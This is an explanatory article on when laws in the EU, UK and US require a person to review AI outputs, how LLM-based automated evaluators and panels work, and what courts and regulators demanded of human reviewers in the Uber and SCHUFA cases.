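# Human review requirements for AI outputs and the limits of automated evaluation

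## What is a human review requirement, and what is an automated evaluator?

A human review requirement is a legal or internal rule that a person must examine an AI output and be able to change the result. Such rules typically cover systems that help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a course of treatment. An automated evaluator is an AI model that scores, approves or flags the output of another AI system. Organisations use evaluators mainly because human reviewers are slow and expensive. The difficulty starts when an organisation must have a person review its AI outputs but could have an evaluator check them at a tiny fraction of the cost.

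A hypothetical benefits office handles 10,000 claims a month. An AI system processes each claim and recommends whether to grant or refuse it, and 200 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong. All figures for this office are illustrative. The office is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions.

### Outputs and decisions

When an AI system shows the word "refuse" on a caseworker's screen, that word is an output. The office makes a decision when it acts on the output, and nothing changes for the claimant until then.

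The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides AI outputs into four categories: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. An estimate of the chance that a claim is fraudulent would be a prediction, and a draft refusal letter would be content. Under the guidelines, a recommendation becomes a decision once software applies it automatically, so the same output, "refuse", can be either. If an office's payment system automatically stops the money in response to that output, the office has made a solely automated decision, meaning one without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result.

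Requiring a person to approve a system's recommendation may not be enough. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as an example of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence contradicts it. Some scholars call the resulting arrangement "quasi-automation". The EDPS advises that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding on its own and organise oversight to match. It does not class every recommendation tool as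 an automated decision-maker.

### Where the reviewer stands

People in the field commonly speak of a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "over the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace these spatial terms with a causal test of whether the decision would come about without that person.

If a decision cannot take effect without a person's approval, the person is a gate. At the benefits office, a caseworker would approve each recommendation before it takes effect, and claims would wait when the caseworker is ill. If the decision would take effect anyway, the person is a switch. The office might release every recommendation after 48 hours unless a supervisor stops it. An older and influential scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if a veto window were just a slightly looser form of approval. Baum and Laux think they differ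 in kind. The difference matters when staff are overworked, because a gate then causes a backlog, while a switch lets through decisions that nobody has looked at.

Approval does not necessarily protect people better than monitoring. A caseworker who must click "approve" on every claim is a gate even if the click is routine, and Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared monitor may do more good than a perfunctory approver. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, one that turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. At the benefits office, ten caseworkers sharing 10,000 claims over 20 working days would each face 50 a day, which leaves less than ten minutes per claim with no breaks (these figures are also illustrative).

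Monitoring is a different kind of work, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes as a cycle. The overseer gathers information about the running system, assesses the risks against the goals of the oversight, and decides whether to override an output, halt the system or do nothing. If a problem is too large for the overseer to fix alone, they report it to another level, such as the developer. The equivalent for individual cases is escalation, which means passing a case from an automated stage to a person, or from one person to a more senior one.

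A person can also review the decision afterwards, if the claimant asks. By then the claimant may have gone weeks without payment. An appeal can still reverse the decision, but only if the claimant knows there is something to appeal against. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, points out that people may not know AI influenced their case, and that they learn little about what happened to their own application from a general description of the system.

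The office can also review a sample of past decisions on its own initiative. Unlike an appeal, such a review mainly serves to correct how the system behaves in future. The EDPS notes that errors in cases outside the sample may never come to light, and that harm in the sampled cases may already have happened. It therefore regards oversight of the running system, while a person can still step in before an output takes effect, as potentially the most consequential kind. This oversight can come days after the system produces an output, as long as the output has not yet taken effect. For example, the office could hold a week's recommendations and release them only after a Friday review.

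Offices can mix these positions. This one might issue grants under supervision, require a caseworker to approve every refusal, and hear appeals against either decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* favours this kind of layering, with individual approval for cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people.

### What the review is for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives an illustrative list of nine reasons why a policymaker might want a person in an automated process. Some have little to do with good decisions, such as to slow the system down, to preserve a job, or to show that somebody has done something. Four purposes matter most for a body like the benefits office. Three correspond to items on the list, but the fourth, lawful authority, does not appear there.

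The obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency once ran a system called MIDAS that accused claimants of fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check. If they didn't reply, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a person had reviewed the accusation, the rate was 44 per cent. That is still terrible, and the comparison was not controlled, so the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. Even so, after a class action the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

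Accuracy alone could satisfy this purpose, because if the benefits office had a system that was never wrong, there would be no errors to catch. But "wrong" would have to be defined broadly. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions are available, which is sound for most patients but useless for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. They also treat a result as needing correction if it fits the data statistically but reproduces a bias that society rejects.

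Review also keeps someone answerable for decisions. A claimant, a court or a newspaper can ask a caseworker why she refused a claim, and can hold her to the reply. A more accurate system gives people fewer reasons to ask, but it does not make anyone answerable. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer may fairly bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, she is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system she could not control.

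Claimants also want to tell their side and get reasons they can accept or contest, and a refusal can be correct without giving them either. The evidence that a human presence helps is modest. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, but the source of the data had a far larger influence. Human review also fails to give claimants a real hearing if the reviewer cannot explain the recommendation and makes up a justification afterwards.

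Lawful authority concerns who has the power to decide. In making a point about causes, Baum and Laux describe a judge who receives a computed risk score and must still decide on parole or a sentence. Even if the score predicted reoffending better than any judge ever had, the power to sentence would still belong to the judge. Similarly, where a statute gives an official the power over benefits, a machine's recommendation does not decide the claim, even if it is correct.

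### How an automated evaluator works

Someone at the office first writes down the standard, which engineers call a rubric. It might require that the income in the recommendation match the payslips, and that the rule behind the recommendation apply to this kind of household. Software then combines the rubric, the claim file and the recommendation into one block of text, called a prompt, and sends it to the evaluator. The evaluator returns a score or a verdict, often with a few lines of reasoning. The software then compares the score with a threshold and either passes the recommendation or flags it.

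Most current automated evaluators of written material are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text. Engineers call such an evaluator an LLM judge. One short prompt template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert evaluator, gives it a question and a response, and instructs it to reason step by step and then give a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Another template gives the model two responses and asks which is better. This comparison helps a developer choose between chatbots, but it is of little use to a benefits office that has only one recommendation per claim.

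A third option is to give the judge a reference solution. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of AI systems on German legal problems, the judge receives the task, a reference solution and the answer under evaluation. It awards points for each step of the reasoning that German law examiners expect, up to 100 in total, and an answer with 50 or more passes. People chose that pass mark, which comes from the German state examination, and the judge only applies it. The benefits office would have to choose its own pass mark. It would also have to work without reference solutions, because nobody has yet worked out the correct answer to a new claim.

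*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes between code-based, model-based and human graders. Ordinary code is fast, cheap and repeatable, and would work well for confirming that the sums in a claim add up, but it fails when a valid answer comes in an unexpected form. Graders that use a language model can handle free text, but they can give different results on different runs, and Anthropic says they need to be calibrated against human graders.

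Automated evaluators are attractive because they cost less than human reviewers. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested LLM evaluators for the research organisation RAND on essays, biology tasks and attempts to make chatbots misbehave. Measured against expert grades, an evaluator with one plain rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Trained caseworkers, however, are closer to the experts than to the non-expert graders. Dev and colleagues call the study a small, preliminary pilot and urge developers to validate an evaluator against experts before deployment.

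### What a panel adds

An evaluator panel combines the verdicts of several automated evaluators using a fixed rule. Verga and colleagues proposed the design for language models in a 2024 paper, which Dussert (2026) summarises in *Who judges the judges?*. They combined the verdicts of smaller models from different families by voting, and the results were closer to human judgements than those of a single large model, at a seventh of the cost.

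Suppose the office runs three evaluators on each claim. It can flag a recommendation when at least two of them object, which is a majority vote, or when any one objects. The second rule will catch more of the wrong recommendations but also delay more of the right ones. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that adding evaluators to a majority vote gave consistent but diminishing returns. Voting helps little when the evaluators have correlated errors, meaning errors on the same items more often than chance would produce.

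Dussert uses disagreement within a panel, which a vote would hide, to decide which cases a person should review. Each criterion, such as data protection or accessibility, has its own specialised judge, and a case goes to a person when the scores diverge beyond a set limit. The idea is appealing for an office that cannot read everything, but Dussert does not test whether disagreement identifies the doubtful cases, leaving that to future work.

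### Catch rate and false flag rate

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer does, whether the reviewer is a person, an evaluator or a panel. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags. The false flag rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong. Suppose that the benefits office installs an evaluator with a catch rate of 70 per cent and a false flag rate of 5 per cent. A month would look like this (illustrative figures):

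| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Correct recommendations | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 630 | 9,370 | 10,000 |

A caseworker who opens the 630 flagged files will find nothing wrong in 490 of them, or 78 per cent. The share is this high, despite a false flag rate of only 5 per cent, because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

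Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The evaluator in the table treats 9,450 of the 10,000 recommendations correctly, or 94.5 per cent. A reviewer who approved every recommendation without reading it would score 98 per cent but catch no errors.

The catch rate and the false flag rate usually rise together. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a search of skin photographs that finds more of the cancers will typically also label more harmless spots as cancerous. If the office set a stricter threshold, the catch rate might rise to 90 per cent and the false flag rate to 15 per cent. The evaluator would then catch 40 more wrong recommendations and flag 980 more correct ones. Whether the stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on how a wrong refusal affects a claimant and how much an hour of a caseworker's time costs.

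The table also depends on knowing which 200 recommendations are wrong, and a real office doesn't know this. To estimate either rate, the office has to have competent people decide a sample of claims from scratch, including claims that the evaluator passed.

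## When does the law require a person to review an AI output?

No general law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States requires a person to check every AI output. Laws require human review only in specific circumstances. Under data protection law, the requirement usually applies when nobody took part in a decision with serious consequences for someone. The EU's AI Act applies based on a system's purpose, so it can apply even when a caseworker makes every decision herself. Other rules cover a single step, such as acting on a face match or dismissing an employee.

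The rules also differ on when review happens. Some stop a decision from taking effect until a person has reviewed it, while others only give the affected person a right to human review afterwards. Benefits offices in France, England and California could run the same software on the same claims and have quite different legal duties to their claimants.

### Decisions that nobody took part in

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds any organisation, public or private, that decides why and how to use personal data. People have a right not to be subject to a decision if three conditions hold:

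- there is a decision about the person
- it rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using data to evaluate or predict something about someone)
- it has legal effects for the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

All three conditions hold if the benefits office lets its payment system stop a claimant's money whenever the AI system recommends refusal. An automatic grant also meets them, because it settles a legal entitlement. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as another example. A film recommendation or an unsent draft letter has no comparable effect.

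The word "solely" leaves the most room for argument. Article 22 does not apply if a caseworker uses the recommendation to decide each claim herself, as long as her part in the decision is real, which courts and regulators have ways of testing. An organisation that only supplies a score may still come under the article. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision where a lender relied heavily on it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds the organisation even if the person concerned never invokes it. By default, a human must therefore take part before the decision takes effect.

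An organisation may still take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Human review then comes after the decision, and only if the person asks for it. If the organisation relies on an authorising law, that law sets the safeguards. The preamble lists human intervention among the safeguards that should exist in every case, but a preamble only helps to interpret the articles and is not binding.

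A public benefits office would normally need a law authorising it to make solely automated decisions, because it has no contract with its claimants, and people who need the money to live can't easily refuse consent. Germany's law, section 31a of Book X of its Social Code, lets an authority issue a benefits decision entirely by automatic means if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. Disability claims are harder to automate because they contain health data. Even when an exception applies, Article 22 allows solely automated decisions on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it requires suitable safeguards in both cases.

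The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop that change, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The current Article 22 remains the law until the institutions agree on a text.

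### Review on request

The UK kept a version of Article 22 after it left the EU, but Articles 22A to 22D replaced it on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 22A covers much the same decisions, those with a legal or similarly significant effect and no "meaningful human involvement". These decisions were previously prohibited by default, but an organisation may now take most of them if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must inform people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

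Article 22B still restricts decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. These can be solely automated only with explicit consent, or where a contract or a law calls for it and there is a substantial public interest. An English office could therefore automate a simple housing claim more easily than a disability claim. The article also bans solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime. Under Article 22D, a minister can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

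The change could save an office a lot of work. If the benefits office refuses 2,500 claims a month and a tenth of the refused claimants ask for human review (illustrative figures), caseworkers would review 250 cases instead of deciding 10,000. But they would see only the errors that claimants noticed and objected to. People who were wrongly paid have little reason to ask for a review, so most mistaken grants would go unexamined.

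California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that give the organisation more choice. They cover businesses under the California Consumer Privacy Act, broadly larger for-profit firms and those that handle or sell a lot of personal data, but not public bodies. The rules apply when a business uses automated technology, without human involvement, for a "significant decision" about financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Under section 7001 of the regulations, human involvement means that a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

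A business that makes such decisions without a person must give notice beforehand and let people opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. A business that lets people opt out in advance can therefore comply without any human review of its automated decisions. For decisions about hiring, allocating work or setting pay, it may not have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal. This exception applies only if the business uses the system solely for that purpose, and the system works and does not unlawfully discriminate. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

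### Systems that need oversight whoever decides

A benefits office can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a caseworker make each decision, but it cannot avoid the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, that way. The Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the uses that make a system high-risk. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Others cover credit scoring, recruitment, dismissal, the marking of students' work, asylum applications and tools that help judges apply the law.

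The benefits entry covers evaluation as well as decisions, so it includes systems that only make recommendations. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's guide to this part of the list, includes systems that check whether existing beneficiaries are entitled to what they receive. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, draft Commission guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Unless a listed system profiles people, its provider can still argue that it poses no significant risk of harm, but must document that assessment.

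Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. It mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. The provider must also supply the system in such a way that the people in charge of oversight are able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
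- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

At the benefits office, the provider might have to warn caseworkers that the system performs poorly on self-employed claimants. It would also have to let caseworkers enter a different result and let supervisors stop the whole run.

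These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Nothing on the list requires anyone to look at each output before it takes effect. In Baum and Laux's terms, a switch may be enough, so a supervisor could watch a stream of automatic grants and intervene when something looks wrong. Because the AI Act leaves data protection law intact, an arrangement can comply with one law and breach the other, and the office would still need a legal basis under the GDPR for granting claims automatically.

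The European Commission's *Article 26* makes deployers responsible for staffing human oversight. They must assign it to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the necessary support. A deployer would break this rule by assigning oversight to someone with no authority to override the system, even if the provider had built an excellent override control. The article sets no ratio of overseers to outputs and no minimum time per case, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to consider that it may present a risk of the kind the Act defines. They must tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists with a decision about them.

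US federal agencies have a comparable rule, set by the White House budget office rather than by statute. Memorandum M-25-21 of 3 April 2025 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or safety. An output can be a principal basis even if an official signs the decision. Agencies must ensure human oversight suited to the use and train the people who operate the system. Where appropriate, they must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

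Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to put these practices in place. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for example if it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The memorandum does not bind states, counties or private companies. It replaced a memorandum from the previous administration, and a later administration can withdraw it.

### The postponed dates in the EU

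Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, entered into force and postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI systems that fall under EU product safety law, such as those in medical devices. According to the regulation's preamble, the EU postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

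Machinery has moved to a separate scheme under the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The preamble lists what the Commission must carry over, including the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act but not the staffing duty in Article 26.

If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant start date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A bank that bought a credit-scoring system in 2026 could therefore remain exempt from Articles 14 and 26 indefinitely, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

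Whether a system gets the extra time depends on when the first unit of its type and model reached the EU market. A benefits office that buys its copy in 2029 can still use the extra time if another customer bought the same system before 2 December 2027 and the design is unchanged. Two offices could therefore start using AI on the same day, but only one would need trained overseers from the outset.

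In the meantime, Article 4 of the AI Act, as amended by the 2026 regulation, imposes a weaker duty. Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among the people who operate their systems, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Steps that must wait for a person

A few provisions require human confirmation before anyone acts on an output. The strictest is Article 14(5) of the AI Act, which covers remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people, typically from a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. A deployer may not act or decide anything on the basis of a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a shopping centre used such a system to spot people it had banned, and if other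 law allowed this at all, two members of staff would have to check a match before a guard approached anyone. The rule does not cover one-to-one verification, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in her passport.

The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, so this exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

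Under another provision, police who scan faces live in public places may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the basis of the system's output, as the European Commission's *Recital 35* explains. This rule is in the Act's chapter on prohibited practices, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 26 contains the same ban for searches of recorded footage, but it does not apply until the postponed dates. Both bans concern the grounds for the decision and do not specify how many people must check the match. An officer who had looked only at the two matching photographs might struggle to show that she had any other grounds.

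Starting on 1 July 2027, California will require human confirmation before some decisions about employees under SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it the first such law in the nation. It applies to private employers, the state, cities and counties. GovBuddy's *SB 947* contains the full signed text.

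Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other information, such as a manager's evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

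Suppose the benefits office is in California and uses software to score its caseworkers, and the software recommends dismissing one of them for closing too few files. A manager would have to look for evidence supporting the recommendation before the office acted on it. If she found that the caseworker handles the most complicated claims, the office might have to disregard the score. The statute also allows her to rely solely on the data that produced the score. This is a weakness because if the case management system had lost some of the caseworker's files, the same data would support the mistaken score.

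An employer that relied primarily on the system must tell the employee so in writing when it announces the decision. The notice must state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and must name someone the employee can contact. If a dispute reaches court and the employer clearly used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the statute. An employee can complain to the Commissioner, but the statute does not provide for employees to sue on their own.

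SB 947 does not define "primarily", so an employer could try to avoid the review requirement by arguing that a score was only one of several factors. The burden of proof makes that argument riskier but does not rule it out. The corroboration rule does not cover hiring, promotion, pay or shift allocation. A union can waive the whole law in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement itself protects workers from algorithmic management.

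### The triggers side by side

| Rule | Who is bound | Trigger | When a person acts | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that control personal data | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Before effect; under the contract and consent exceptions, afterwards on request | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisations that control personal data | Same kind of decision | Afterwards, on request; before effect for some decisions, mainly on sensitive data | 5 February 2026 |
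| California privacy rules | Businesses under the state's privacy act | Significant decision without human involvement | On appeal, if the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly providers | High-risk system | While the system is in use | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (products) |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers | High-risk system | While the system is in use | Same dates as Article 14 |
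| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Providers, for checks by deployers | Match from remote biometric identification | Before any action; two people | 2 December 2027 |
| SB 947 | California employers | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on an automated output | Before the decision | 1 July 2027 |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Output that is a principal basis for a high-impact decision | During use, and on appeal where appropriate | 3 April 2026 |

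The AI Act dates in the table are for new systems.

### Outputs that no such rule covers

Most AI outputs trigger none of these rules. Nobody has to read a translation, meeting summary, piece of code or chatbot answer before someone uses it, unless it feeds into a decision about a person that one of the rules covers. For example, a summary of a benefits claim can matter as much as a recommendation if the caseworker reads nothing else.

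The laws also leave out some outputs that affect people directly. Annex III of the AI Act covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not of car or home insurance, and its entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply to such systems if nobody takes part in the decision and the effect is serious enough. It protects only individuals, so a company that loses a contract because of an automated score cannot rely on it. It also usually excludes decisions with minor effects, such as which advertisement someone sees.

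Other gaps depend on where a person lives. If a private landlord in Ohio rejects a tenant based on a score, no rule in the table gives the tenant a right to human review. Colorado has its own law on automated decisions, and separate rules cover insurance denials and appeals against content moderation.

Claimants at a California benefits office are in a similar position. The federal memorandum does not bind a state office, the state's privacy rules do not bind public bodies, and SB 947 binds the office only as an employer. A caseworker dismissed based on a software score would have a right to human corroboration, but a claimant refused benefits based on a software recommendation would have to rely on older law that was not written with AI in mind. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the US Constitution requires a hearing before an authority cuts off someone's welfare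 payments. The main federal benefit programmes also give refused applicants a hearing if they ask for one.

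## What must a reviewer do for the review to count?

Article 22 of the GDPR and its UK successor do not apply once a person takes a real part in a decision, so organisations that want to avoid these rules point to their reviewers. Courts and regulators then examine what those reviewers actually do. For a review to count, someone must consider the individual case before the decision takes effect, with the information, competence, time, independence and authority to reach a different result. The organisation must also be able to prove that this happened, which Uber could not do when drivers sued it in Amsterdam.

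### The drivers Uber accused of fraud

Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions, and Uber replied that people had. According to the case summary in WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber's software only detected signs of fraud, and the company deactivated an account when two employees on its risk team agreed. The lower court accepted that people had made the decisions.

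On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that internal protocols told the two employees to analyse other facts besides the software's findings before they confirmed a fraud. But Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced these decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the Kraków risk team had talked to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. The court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

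The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before deactivating the account, which made it plausible enough that a person had really intervened. Article 22 does not require an interview in every case, but an interview can give the reviewer facts that the software did not have.

Real human involvement can leave the person affected by a decision with less information. The court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions, so the fourth driver did not get an explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision a person formally makes. The drivers who won also had to wait, because Uber failed to comply with the April ruling. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to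 Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

Uber lost despite having a second reviewer and a written protocol. The ruling depended on what Uber could show, so a company with the same procedure and better records might have won. The benefits office could also require two signatures on every refusal and still lose in court if its files did not show what the caseworkers had looked at.

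### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch data protection authority investigated a separate group of deactivations after 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation. It handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000, the second-largest yet under the GDPR.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems monitored how people drove and how customers rated them, and suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, for example when the software concluded that someone had taken a detour to inflate the fare. Drivers with low ratings could lose their accounts temporarily or permanently. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The decisions also affected drivers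 significantly, because they could not earn money through Uber while blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first. On that reasoning, reviewing a suspension afterwards is not enough, because the driver's income stops at once.

Uber disputes the finding. Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide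 turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4 per cent. PPC Land, a news site on digital advertising, reports that Uber has appealed and that the authority says Uber has stopped the conduct.

The appeal could change the outcome for permanent deactivations, where the two sides disagree about whether a person was involved. The finding on temporary suspensions looks harder to overturn, since Uber's main reply is that the suspensions were short. Either way, the fine is less informative than the 2023 ruling about how good a review must be, because the authority found no reviewer whose work it could assess.

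In a collective claim, WIE International argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when software sets the pay for a ride and chooses which driver receives the offer. If the claim succeeds, Article 22 would apply much more broadly. Nobody could realistically review every ride offer before a driver sees it, so Uber would need to rely on one of the article's exceptions or change how it allocates work.

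### A score that settles the matter

Uber employed the people who were supposed to check its software, but in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), the score and the final decision came from different companies. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it had not decided anything, because lenders choose whom to lend to.

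The EU's Court of Justice disagreed on 7 December 2023. Its test is whether a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had stated that banks refuse a loan in almost every case when the score is too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender does not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency would not have to answer.

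Suppose a contractor scores claims for the benefits office, and caseworkers refuse nearly everyone who scores below 40. The contractor may then be making the decision, even though a caseworker signs each refusal. The ruling concerned contracts, so applying it to a public benefit would extend it, but the same gap in protection would exist. It is unclear how heavily caseworkers must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. The court gave no percentage, and caseworkers who check every file properly will still agree with an accurate score most of the time.

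An authority can use a score more safely to choose which cases get a closer look. In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority advised that public bodies may select cases this way without a specific law, provided they have first investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses the selected cases (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, has had trouble with the last condition. Its response to the regulator's criticism lists the concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet show that it did.

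### What the reviewer needs

Regulators have described in more detail what separates a real review from a token one. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives its criteria in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft on automated decision-making (ADM). The ICO updated it on 31 March 2026 and it was still a draft in June, so the wording may change. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, put *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) out for consultation in March 2025 and announced the final version that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). It offers the text as a practical aid, and the consultation version warns readers not to treat it as a checklist.

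A reviewer needs the information behind the score. The Dutch consultation text gives the example of a claim that looks fraudulent because someone misplaced a comma in an amount. Another claim might have an empty address field because the authorities protect that person's address. A caseworker would probably recognise both problems if she could see the original form. She should also be able to correct the data, consider facts that the system ignores and, where appropriate, contact the claimant. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge which information matters; a screen that shows only a risk score and two buttons would probably not give them that room.

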